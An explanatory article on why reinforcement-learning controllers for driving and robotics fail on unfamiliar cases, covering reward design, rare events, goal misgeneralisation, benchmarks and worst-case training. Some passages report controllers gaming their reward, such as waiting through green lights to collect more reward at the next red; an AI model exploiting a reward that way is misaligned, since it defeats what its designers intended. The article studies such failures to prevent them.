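# Adversarial training and scenario diversification for reinforcement-learning controllers in safety-critical automation

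## Learned controllers and the cases they are tested on

A controller is the part of an automated machine that turns sensor readings into actions, such as a steering angle, a thrust or a valve setting. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from equations of motion or written them as rules. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Researchers call the resulting controller a policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) surveys uses in driving, robotics, industrial control and energy management, and reports that these controllers often perform well in familiar conditions but struggle when those conditions change slightly. Researchers usually call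 such controllers brittle. Adversarial training and scenario diversification are two families of methods that modify ordinary training to try to make controllers less brittle.

### The training loop

An automated car has to keep its lane and brake for obstacles, and two published systems each handle one of these tasks. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of real road. Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to brake for a pedestrian.

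The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. A controller rarely sees all of it. The braking controller receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position at each of the last five time steps, 15 numbers in all. Whether the pedestrian is about to step out is also part of the state, but no sensor measures it. An action is what the controller does in response. Every tenth of a second, the braking controller picks one of four decelerations: 0, 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The simulator then advances one time step and returns new readings and a reward, which is a single number.

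The designer has to write the reward. Chae and colleagues used

r = −(0.001·d² + 0.1)·Δv − (0.01·v² + 100)·C

where d is the distance to the pedestrian, Δv the speed shed in this step, v the current speed, and C equals 1 if the car comes within three metres of a crossing pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Shedding one metre per second costs 2.6 points at a distance of 50 metres and only 0.2 points at 10 metres, while a collision costs a little over 100. Good behaviour under this reward is to leave braking until the car is fairly near, and then to brake without fail.

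An episode is one run of the task. Here it begins when the sensors detect a pedestrian and ends when the car stops, hits the pedestrian or drives past, or when the pedestrian reaches the far side. The return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less (Kendall and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step into the future). The goal of training is to find the controller with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the training distribution. This distribution consists of the scenarios the simulator generates, each weighted by how often it occurs. The braking controller's training distribution is simple enough to describe almost completely. The car starts at 10 to 60 km/h on a straight road, and the pedestrian stands on the near or the far side with equal probability. In half of the episodes the pedestrian crosses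 at 2 to 4 m/s, stepping out when the car is 1.5 to 4 seconds away.

Training changes the weights of a neural network, and each change is a policy update. Chae and colleagues' network estimates the return that would follow each of four braking levels, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm later compares that estimate with the reward received plus the best estimate for the next state, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. A more popular algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has the network output probabilities of actions instead. It collects a batch of experience, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, limits how far one round of updates can change the controller, then discards the batch and collects another. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran PPO for 300 million steps in the driving simulator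 CARLA. Their controller's driving score (the share of the route completed, reduced for every infraction) was 64, compared with 31 for a version trained for 10 million steps with smaller batches.

Two problems often arise in this loop. First, the reward may encourage behavior the designer never wanted. Jaeger and colleagues found that an older reward function for driving gave the car credit at every step for holding the correct speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some controllers learned to stay stopped through the green and earn more reward at the next red. The researchers' replacement rewards only progress along the route, up to 100%, and ends the episode at a collision. Second, failures become scarce. Chae and colleagues found so few collisions in the stored experience that training kept fluctuating. They put collisions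 in a separate memory and mixed 10 of them into every batch of 32 ordinary steps, after which the return settled within about 2,000 episodes.

In 10,000 runs at each of several warning times, the trained braking controller hit no pedestrians when it had more than 1.5 seconds of warning. Some collisions occurred below 1.5 seconds, which was also the lower limit of the training range. Chae and colleagues attribute them to cars going too fast to stop even under full braking. The tests used the same road, car and pedestrian behaviors as training, so they provide little evidence of how the controller would handle a wet road or a cyclist.

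### Safety-critical automation, and control from equations

Whether that gap matters depends on who can catch a mistake. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* (Song, 2024) compares game-playing programs, coding assistants and self-driving controllers. A mistake by a game-playing program loses a game, while a coding assistant's suggestions are read by a programmer. A self-driving controller is often the last stage before the wheels, in a product meant to remove the safety driver. Its errors therefore take effect directly and may cause irreversible harm, which is a reasonable working definition of safety-critical automation.

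It also makes average return a poor way to judge a controller. With the braking reward above, one collision in every thousand episodes lowers the average by about 0.1 points, half the penalty for slowing by one metre per second at a distance of 10 metres. Song's standard is that a controller should avoid irreversible, catastrophic states in the situations where it is expected to operate, so someone must specify those situations.

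An engineer designing a braking controller from equations would start with the stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 60 km/h and 9.8 m/s², that is about 14 metres. If rain halves the grip, the engineer halves a, and the distance doubles. The assumption about grip is explicit, and anyone can check which speeds and surfaces the design works for. Chae and colleagues' network has about 23,000 weights, none of which represents grip. Its braking timing is fitted to the four decelerations used in training, and there is no obvious place to correct it without retraining.

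Hand-built controllers, by contrast, are limited by what their designers foresaw. On the CARLA benchmark where Jaeger and colleagues' learned controller scored 64, a rule-based planner named PDM-Lite scored 73. PDM-Lite was given the type and parameters of each scenario in advance, information that would not be available on a real road, and it had special rules for some scenarios. Learning removes the need to write a rule for each case, but nobody knows exactly which cases the resulting controller covers.

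### Four ways a test case can be new

A scenario is one complete setting of the task: the physics, the starting state, the surroundings and how other actors behave. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides scenarios into a training set and a test set, and defines the generalisation gap as the controller's expected return on the training set minus its expected return on the test set. A test is held-out if its scenarios, or whole kinds of scenario, were kept out of training. Much of the field's earlier work tested controllers in exactly the environment they had trained in. The gap needs to be read alongside the test score, because a controller that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of zero.

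Held-out scenarios can differ from training in quite different ways, and a method that helps with one may do nothing for another.

The physics can change, as when the road is slippery, the car carries a heavy load, or the brakes have worn. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than sixty test tasks, separates changes inside the machine, such as a simulated robot's torso length going from 0.3 to 0.5, from outside changes such as wind and friction. It puts corrupted actions, where the motor does something other than what the controller commanded, in a separate category. Schott and colleagues count corrupted actions as changes to the dynamics, which seems more useful here because changed physics and corrupted actions both alter the effect of a given command.

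Fog, a dirty lens, a biased speedometer or a deliberate attack on the camera can change the sensor readings without changing the physics. Schott and colleagues point out that a false reading affects the future only if it changes the controller's action, whereas a push changes the next state whatever the controller does. Simple experiments in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) are consistent with this. Four learned controllers balanced a pole on a simulated cart. A very large error in the readings made no difference when it lasted two time steps, while a two-step push on the pole toppled it once the push was strong enough. However, performance quickly collapsed when the errors kept recurring in a sawtooth pattern.

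Other actors can behave differently. Drivers in a new city may leave smaller gaps, or pedestrians may cross more boldly. Mathematically, other actors can be treated as part of the physics. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but leave them out of their survey, saying the methods differ. There is good reason to treat them separately, because other drivers, unlike a slippery road, react to the car. Changing the controller therefore also changes the test.

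Finally, the situation can be of a kind that training never contained, whereas the first three changes alter something the simulator already represents. The braking controller, for example, trained with a single pedestrian who either crossed or stood still, and no setting of that simulator would put a ladder in the lane. Schott and colleagues set most such cases aside as a separate problem. The boundary is fuzzy, since a pedestrian who turns back halfway could count as a new behaviour or a new kind of situation. But the practical difference is large, because a designer can widen the range of friction in training but has no range to adjust for something nobody thought to model.

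Real cases combine these kinds of change. Heavy rain, for example, reduces grip, blurs the camera image and makes other drivers slow down. Difficulty also depends on how far a test case is from the training cases. A friction value between two that the controller trained on is usually an easier test than one outside that range. Kirk and colleagues call the first case interpolation and the second extrapolation.

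### The two families of method

In adversarial training, a controller trains while a second program, the adversary, chooses conditions to make it fail. These can be disturbances (changes to the machine or its physics), perturbations (changes to the readings alone) or whole scenarios. The adversary is usually trained too, its reward rises when the controller does badly, and a budget limits the size of its interventions.

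Scenario diversification trains a controller on a wider range of scenarios, without necessarily seeking the worst one. The hope is that, with a large enough training set, the test case "may appear as just another variation" (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Song identifies a drawback of each method. As a controller trained under random variation improves, it encounters its remaining failures less and less often. An adversary searches for those failures, but its task tends to be easier than the controller's, and the controller may never learn to beat it.

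### Learning by imitation

Many driving controllers are trained by imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. A network is fitted to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert. This is supervised learning, the technique behind image classifiers. For each recorded state sᵢ with expert action aᵢ, training reduces the average error between the controller's output π(sᵢ) and aᵢ. Imitation learning uses no reward, and its basic version, behavioural cloning, uses no simulator either.

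Imitation learning trains the controller on states recorded from the expert's driving. This is a weakness in closed loop, where each action changes what the controller senses next. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the expert's path, where the data are thinner and the next error is likely to be larger. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) therefore treats low error on held-out recordings as necessary but far from sufficient for good driving. A reinforcement-learning controller also drifts off course during training, but it loses reward for doing so and practises recovering.

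In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained one small network in different ways on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. Behavioural cloning scored 53.64 when the surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths and 32.36 when they reacted to the test car. Closed-loop training with PPO raised these scores to 90.38 and 86.51. This method combines imitation with reinforcement learning, because its reward measures how closely the car tracks the recorded human driver's position and speed. The result is therefore stronger evidence for closed-loop training than for reinforcement learning with a hand-written goal. The gap is also partly due to a weak baseline. Retraining networks adapted from three stronger imitation planners raised scores in reacting traffic by 1 to 5 points.

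The same experiments clearly show the effect of a change in how other actors behave. Four purpose-built imitation planners scored between 84 and 90 in replayed traffic, but 7 to 11 points lower when the other cars reacted. The change in traffic was mild, because the reactive cars followed a simple car-following rule. The closed-loop controller lost about 4 points, although it too had trained only with replayed traffic. Canevaro and colleagues hypothesise that the imitation planners had learned to infer the right action from the positions of the replayed cars, a cue that fails once those cars respond. Jaeger and colleagues' controller, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that did not use expert recordings, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic.

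A controller trained by imitation may fail because of compounding errors that one trained by reinforcement learning has already learned to correct, so a remedy that works on the first may do little for the second. Results on how broad the training data need to be are more likely to apply to both, because neither kind of controller gets practice in scenarios left out of its training.

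## Why a trained controller fails on cases it has not seen

A trained controller can fail for at least six reasons on a case that was rare or absent in its training. Real failures usually have several of these causes, and the record of a single crash is seldom enough to separate them. Most of the evidence that isolates one cause comes from games and simulators, where researchers can change one factor and hold the rest constant.

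### Rare events barely move the average return

Suppose a hazard occurs in one episode in 100,000, and mishandling it loses 200 points. A controller that ignores the hazard loses an average of 200/100,000 = 0.002 points per episode. Now suppose a precaution, such as slowing slightly at every parked van, would prevent that loss completely but reduce the score by 0.01 points per episode. The precaution loses five times as many points as it saves, so an optimiser that works perfectly will drop it. It would be worth keeping only if the designer raised the penalty above 1,000 points or the hazard occurred more than once in 20,000 episodes. The training has worked correctly, since it has produced the best controller for the average that the designer chose.

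Even when a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, training may never find it. The return of Chae and colleagues' braking controller settled within about 2,000 episodes, and a run of that length has only a 2% chance of including a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 episodes. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why seeing the hazard a few times is not enough either. A policy update estimates how to change the network's weights by averaging over a batch of experience. Crashes and near misses provide most of the information about safety. Ordinary driving contributes nothing on average, but its individual contributions vary randomly around zero. If a typical contribution is equally large in both groups, which Liu and Feng think plausible early in training, including the ordinary data multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least 1/ρ, where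 ρ is the share of critical events. If one event in a million is critical, that factor is at least a million. Training on crashes alone would not solve this, because the algorithm also needs near misses to learn what avoided a crash.

*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) tested the effect of rarity directly, in a task where a controller chooses partners to cooperate with. The share of events that mattered ranged from all to one in ten, with 24 training runs for each setting. As important events became rarer, PPO fell further behind an evolutionary method, which scores whole controllers instead of estimating a gradient from their actions. Rarity only marginally affected the evolutionary method, so the important events were still learnable. The events that matter for road safety are much rarer than one in ten.

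Testing a finished controller by its average cost can also miss how bad its worst episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a controller with a safety cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averages four times the budget. They then tested five standard algorithms designed to keep average cost within a budget, using simulated robots that navigate around hazards. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only one combination fits the example, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst tenth averaging 139. The other eight also exceeded the budget on average, so the mean alone would have shown that they were unsafe.

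Random testing also finds few failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five controllers to keep a simulated humanoid standing, using just under 300,000 episodes for each. After training, the median controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 further episodes, more than training used, for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. One of the five no longer fell from any of the starting positions that had made it fall during training, but it still fell from others.

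### Memorising the training scenarios

That humanoid had learned to handle particular cases without mastering the task. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common this is with CoinRun, a video game they built for the purpose. A character starts at the left end of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the right end, which gives the only reward. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. The researchers trained controllers with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on a new level every episode. They then tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

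| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The new levels were the same kind as the training levels and no harder, but a controller that had practically perfected 100 training levels still failed a third of the new ones. In a second game, which used random mazes, the gap between performance on training mazes and new mazes closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. These experiments are from 2018 and used small networks, so the counts are a poor guide to how many scenarios a modern driving controller needs. The pattern also appears in games other than CoinRun. *Learning Curricula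 in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO leaves significant gaps in all 16 games of Procgen, a later suite of generated games in which controllers usually train on 200 or 500 levels.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that limited training scenarios cause a further problem that ordinary image classification does not have. Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. A new zoo's map also contains the answer, but a robot that has seen only a few maps may misread it. If it misreads more than one in twenty new maps, looking through the windows would have been the better policy.

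A task is fully observed if the current readings contain everything relevant to the next decision, and partly observed otherwise. The zoo is fully observed, because the map gives the location. However, many different ways of reading maps fit a small set of training zoos equally well, and the controller can't tell from those zoos which one is right elsewhere. This has the same effect on the controller as hiding the location. Formally, its expected return at test time is its average return over all the environments consistent with the training data, each weighted by its probability (assuming the initial probabilities were sensible). The best policy for that average may involve checking, hedging or trying a second guess. Standard training gives the controller no reason to learn any of these, because nothing is uncertain in the training scenarios.

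Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this by turning image labelling into a control task. The controller sees a picture of a garment and guesses its category. A wrong guess loses one point, and the episode continues with the same picture. A controller trained in the standard way repeated a wrong first guess until the episode ended. Two modified versions performed just as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a miss, and the other went down its list of candidates, which loses at most nine points when there are ten categories. Similarly, a self-driving car might keep misreading an unusual junction because slowing down for another look never increased its reward in training.

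### Shortcuts that worked in training

More training levels help only if they vary in the relevant way. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The controllers still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so more levels of the same kind could not have taught the controllers which one was the goal. Going right also appears to be easier to learn.

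A repetition of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) used 100,000 training levels, far more than the 16,000 at which the gap Cobbe and colleagues measured had almost closed. The controller collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline controller included to measure how often the coin gets collected in passing.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the controller's skills carry over to the new situation but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended objective. They argue that this could be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable controller can get much further towards a wrong objective. The goal "go right" is inferred from behaviour, and the controllers might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further tests favoured going right.

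The shortcut can also be a color. In one maze experiment, a controller was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Controllers can also learn a cue that matches the reward imperfectly. In another maze, they earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had two chests for every key, so collecting every key helped them earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the controllers often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

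In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the controller to find coins anywhere. In mazes, however, Langosco and colleagues' controllers kept using location as a cue until the reward could appear across quite a large region. Someone, or some algorithm, must also find a coincidence before choosing scenarios that break it.

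### Steep responses to small changes in the input

A neural network's output can change a lot when its input changes a little. If the braking controller's estimated returns for no braking and full braking are nearly equal, a tiny error in the speed reading can switch the car from one to the other. The return depends on what the controller does at the readings that occur in training, so it does not directly limit how sharply the output changes between or beyond those readings.

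Having many inputs makes this worse. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size CoinRun uses, contains 12,288 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness level moves a steering output 0.001 degrees left or right. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is around 0.1 degrees (0.001 × √12,288). If every change pushes the same way, the total is about 12 degrees, although no pixel has changed by more than one level. The calculation is approximate because it treats the network as linear over this small range, but it suggests why a controller can pass tests with random noise and still fail under a deliberate search. Similarly, opponents trained to find weaknesses have beaten Go programs that no human could match in ordinary play.

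Driving models can also respond abruptly to modest changes in a scene. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested PlanT 2.0, a driving model that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, at construction sites in CARLA. It got a perfect score at the standard sites but scored zero when the traffic cones were removed and the large warning sign was left in place. It also made a full evasive manoeuvre in response to a mailbox on the centre line, well clear of the car's path. These failures partly reflect a shortcut, since the model had evidently tied the manoeuvre to cone-like objects, and removing the cones is not a tiny change to its input. The results therefore show an abrupt response but do not prove that the network is steep in the narrower sense of the pixel calculation.

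Not all models are this sensitive. When the researchers partly covered stop signs with snow, stickers or other textures, three of the four strongest models they tested were unaffected. The fourth, SimLingo, went from committing stop-sign infractions in 6% of scenarios to 33%, mostly because it stopped too far from the line.

### Errors that build up in closed loop

A small steering error matters mainly because of what follows it. Suppose a car checks its sideways offset x from the lane centre ten times a second. Each step adds one centimetre of new error, and the controller's steering multiplies the existing offset by a factor a:

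xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + 1

With a = 0.9, each correction removes a tenth of the offset, which settles at 10 centimetres. With a = 1.05 and the same new error per step, each correction increases the offset slightly, and the car is two metres off within about five seconds. Unfamiliar positions are dangerous because the controller's corrections there may be too weak or point the wrong way, raising a from below 1 to above 1.

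The gain from closed-loop training in DriveMLP and the damage from recurring reading errors in Glossop's cart-and-pole tests both fit this account. Tests on recordings can miss the effect because the recorded car never goes where the controller would have taken it. For this reason, *Bench2Drive*, a driving benchmark built on CARLA, criticizes the common practice of scoring driving models by their distance from a recorded path.

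Reinforcement learning gives a controller practice at recovering, but only from the positions it reaches in training. A gust of wind or a faulty steering motor could push it into a position it has not practised recovering from. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe recovery from such interference as under-explored, even for planners that perform strongly on familiar data. They propose a benchmark that tests this recovery together with unfamiliar road layouts.

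### Differences between the simulator and the machine

Most of these controllers train in simulators, and every simulator differs from the real world in some way. In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) call this difference the reality gap. They still consider simulators indispensable because training real cars and drones by trial and error is prohibitively expensive and dangerous.

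Optimisation can make a small modelling error dangerous. Training reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong, and tends to use up any safety margin that the reward function does not reward. For example, the braking controller's reward favours braking late. From 60 km/h, the simulated car can stop in 14.2 metres. If worn tyres limit the real car's deceleration to 8 m/s², it needs 17.4 metres. The extra 3.2 metres is more than the three-metre distance at which the simulator counts a collision, so a controller that had learned to stop just outside that distance would hit the pedestrian.

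The behaviour of other road users is harder to model than tyres. Liu and Feng point out that a dangerous manoeuvre may have a probability of around one in a million, so even a tiny error in the modelled probability can be large relative to the true value. Training with simulated drivers who cut in twice as often as real ones may make the controller too cautious, but if they never cut in, it learns nothing about being cut off.

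This cause is hard to isolate experimentally because a real machine differs from its simulator in many ways at once. Swapping one simulated traffic model for another is a more controlled substitute. The imitation planners did worse in nuPlan's reactive traffic after such a swap, between two simple models of traffic on the same streets. Developers commonly vary the simulator's settings during training to cover such differences.

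### Where driving models stand on unfamiliar scenarios

Fail2Drive, a fairly recent benchmark, measures how much these weaknesses matter. Gerstenecker and colleagues built it because CARLA benchmarks usually test models on the kinds of scenario they were trained on. It has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA content, and the other keeps the same road, starting points and traffic but adds a new scenario from one of 17 classes, which include animals crossing, oddly parked cars and completely blocked roads. The rules forbid training on any of the new scenarios.

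| Model | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on unfamiliar routes (%) | Relative change (%) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 | −7.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 | −8.7 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 | −6.0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 | −14.0 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 | −24.3 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 | −17.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 | −27.0 |

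The preprint's headline figure is an average fall in success rate of 22.8%. This is the mean of the seven models' relative changes, and the equivalent fall in percentage points is about 15. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on driving models, gives the calculation as the unfamiliar score minus the familiar score, divided by the familiar score. The average includes three models that performed poorly on the familiar routes. The four stronger models had an average relative fall of 26%, or about 21 percentage points.

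All seven models learned to imitate recorded expert driving, although the Fail2Drive paper does not list their training methods. The paper cites planners trained by reinforcement learning, including Jaeger and colleagues' CaRL, but reports no tests of them. The results therefore apply to reinforcement learning only indirectly, and this table does not show how far the performance of a controller trained that way would fall.

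The kind of novelty made a large difference. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine success rate with a driving score that also counts infractions. For the four stronger models, this combined score fell by only 7% when the car had to slow or stop for something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Two models that explicitly detect objects did better with deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than with pigs and crocodiles. The four stronger models' combined score fell by 54% when the situation required unfamiliar behaviour. All four drove into a wall across the road, which usually had a photograph of a road on it. One of them, TransFuser++, has a laser scanner that measures distances directly.

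However, the 54% probably overstates the effect of novelty. Routes with a wall or a blocked road are compared with familiar routes on the same road with nothing in the way, so the comparison also includes the added difficulty of dealing with a hazard. The new scenarios were still solvable, since the rule-based planner PDM-Lite, with rules extended to cover them, completed 95% of the unfamiliar routes.

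The comparison is fairer for routes with an unfamiliar obstacle to steer around, because the familiar routes paired with them also contain an obstacle. The combined score of the four stronger models was 34% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. On the hardest of these scenarios, built from objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles, the four models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one collision, the obstacle was plainly visible in TransFuser++'s laser data, but the model had not marked anything there.

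## Training for the worst case instead of the average

Ordinary training can ignore a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 episodes because it maximises an average. Adversarial training maximises something else. Let π be the controller and p the transition probabilities, meaning the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. The expected return is

R(π, p) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

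where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, and E is the average over everything random in the episode. Ordinary training fixes p at the simulator's values and looks for

max over π of R(π, p).

Adversarial training gives the adversary a set U containing every alternative within its budget, and looks for

max over π of [min over p in U of R(π, p)].

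For each candidate controller, the adversary picks the option in U that lowers the return most. Training favors the candidate with the highest worst-case return. Researchers call this the min-max objective. It still averages over any randomness that the adversary does not control.

In the earlier example, ordinary training dropped a precaution that lost 0.01 points per episode, because the 200-point hazard was so rare. If the adversary can decide whether the hazard occurs, preventing it is worth the full 200 points, so training keeps the precaution. But the min-max objective ignores how likely anything in U is, so training would also keep a precaution that lost 150 points in every episode, such as crawling along the whole route.

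### Averaging over the worst few percent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a compromise between the average and the worst case, is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, note that it equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α shrinks to zero. Suppose α is 5% and episodes are otherwise alike. The hazard then occurs in one in 5,000 of the worst 5% of episodes, and ignoring it lowers CVaR by 0.04 points, so the 0.01-point precaution is worth taking but the 150-point one is not.

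Chow and colleagues proved that CVaR equals the worst-case expected cost under an adversary with a limited budget. The adversary can multiply the probability of individual transitions, but the product of its multipliers along an episode may not exceed 1/α. With α at 10%, it can make an episode at most ten times as likely. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, where one episode in ten cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, this adversary can make the bad episodes certain, which raises the expected cost from 10 to 100, the average of the worst tenth. The budget covers the whole episode, so the adversary can't use large multipliers at every step. Doubling the chance of a bad turn at each of 20 steps would make an episode about a million times as likely, but a budget of ten allows only three doublings.

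CVaR changes which controller counts as best, but it does not make the hazard more frequent in training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses a trained adversary to produce the bad episodes. The limit on the adversary's force takes the place of α, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile of outcomes. This correspondence is an intuition, unlike Chow and colleagues' equivalence, which is a theorem.

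### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the training loop. It has states, actions, rewards and a table of transition probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table with a set of tables, U, usually called the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026) writes in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, in applications, U typically contains every table within some distance of an estimate made from data.

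A controller's guaranteed return can depend heavily on whether the adversary chooses once or repeatedly. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a controller repeatedly picks one of two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth 0, and then the controller returns to the start. The adversary fixes at the outset which action is the good one. A controller without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, which earns half the available return. One with memory tosses a coin once, sees where it ends up, and chooses correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed return is 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it, out of a possible 4.74. Memory would not help if the adversary could choose again on every visit. A car on a road whose grip is unknown but constant corresponds to the case where the adversary chooses once, so its controller should benefit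 from inferring the grip while driving.

Even for a fixed controller, finding the worst member of U can be hard. Grand-Clément shows that, for some uncertainty sets, it is as hard as deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. No known algorithm solves all large instances of that problem efficiently. To avoid this difficulty, researchers usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of the others. The adversary's problem then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with the controller's losses as its reward, which is why reinforcement learning can train an adversary.

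Letting the adversary choose the dynamics in each state independently makes it stronger than it should be. Rain makes a whole road slippery, but a rectangular adversary can set the grip of each stretch separately and might put ice exactly where each controller brakes. Chow and colleagues similarly call rectangular sets very conservative because they allow the worst case to occur at every time step.

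### The zero-sum game and its equilibrium

Pinto and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game. At each step, the controller and the adversary both observe the state and act. The controller receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the two rewards always sum to zero. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. For this game, the equilibrium return satisfies

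max over π of [min over μ of R(π, μ)] = min over μ of [max over π of R(π, μ)]

where μ is the adversary's policy. The equation means that it makes no difference which player has to commit to a policy first.

In one round of the two-action example, if the controller must commit to an action first, the adversary makes that action the bad one and the controller gets nothing. If the adversary must commit first, the controller gets the full point. If both can randomise, each tosses a coin and the controller expects half a point, whoever commits first.

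The equation describes the game's solution but gives no practical way to reach it with large neural networks. Pinto and colleagues consider that solving the game exactly would take too much computation, so they train the two players in turn. Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, warn that simple gradient training of both players may fail even in linear problems, where the equilibrium is known to exist and both players' best policies are linear functions of the state. They use an algorithm that solves for the adversary's best response before each controller update and has convergence guarantees for these problems.

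### A linear example from H-infinity control

Control engineers designed for the worst case long before deep reinforcement learning. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, cite a 1978 result by Doyle that controllers with the best average performance can be extremely fragile to small changes in the machine's dynamics. H-infinity control instead limits the worst-case ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, where energy means the sum of squares over time. Pinto and colleagues were inspired by H-infinity control and treat modelling errors as extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction acts like a force opposing the motion.

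A one-dimensional system is enough to show what this kind of robustness costs. The following is an original calculation that uses Lee and colleagues' equations, and its numbers do not come from their paper. Suppose a ship is x metres off course, and at each step

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where u is the correction and w is the disturbance. Each step costs x² + u², and the controller corrects a fixed fraction K of the error, so u = −Kx. With no disturbance, the cheapest choice is K = 0.618, which gives a total cost of 1.618 times the squared starting error.

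Now add an adversary that chooses w and pays a price β for every unit of w². The controller minimises the sum of x² + u² − βw², and the adversary maximises it. Suppose the value of this game, starting from error x, is Vx². After the correction, the error would be y = x + u. The adversary picks w to maximise V(y + w)² − βw², so it pushes the ship further off course by w = Vy/(β − V). That leaves a value of My², where M = βV/(β − V). The controller's best reply is the u that minimises u² + M(x + u)², which gives K = M/(1 + M) and V = 1 + K. Combining these equations gives

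K² + K = β/(β − 1)

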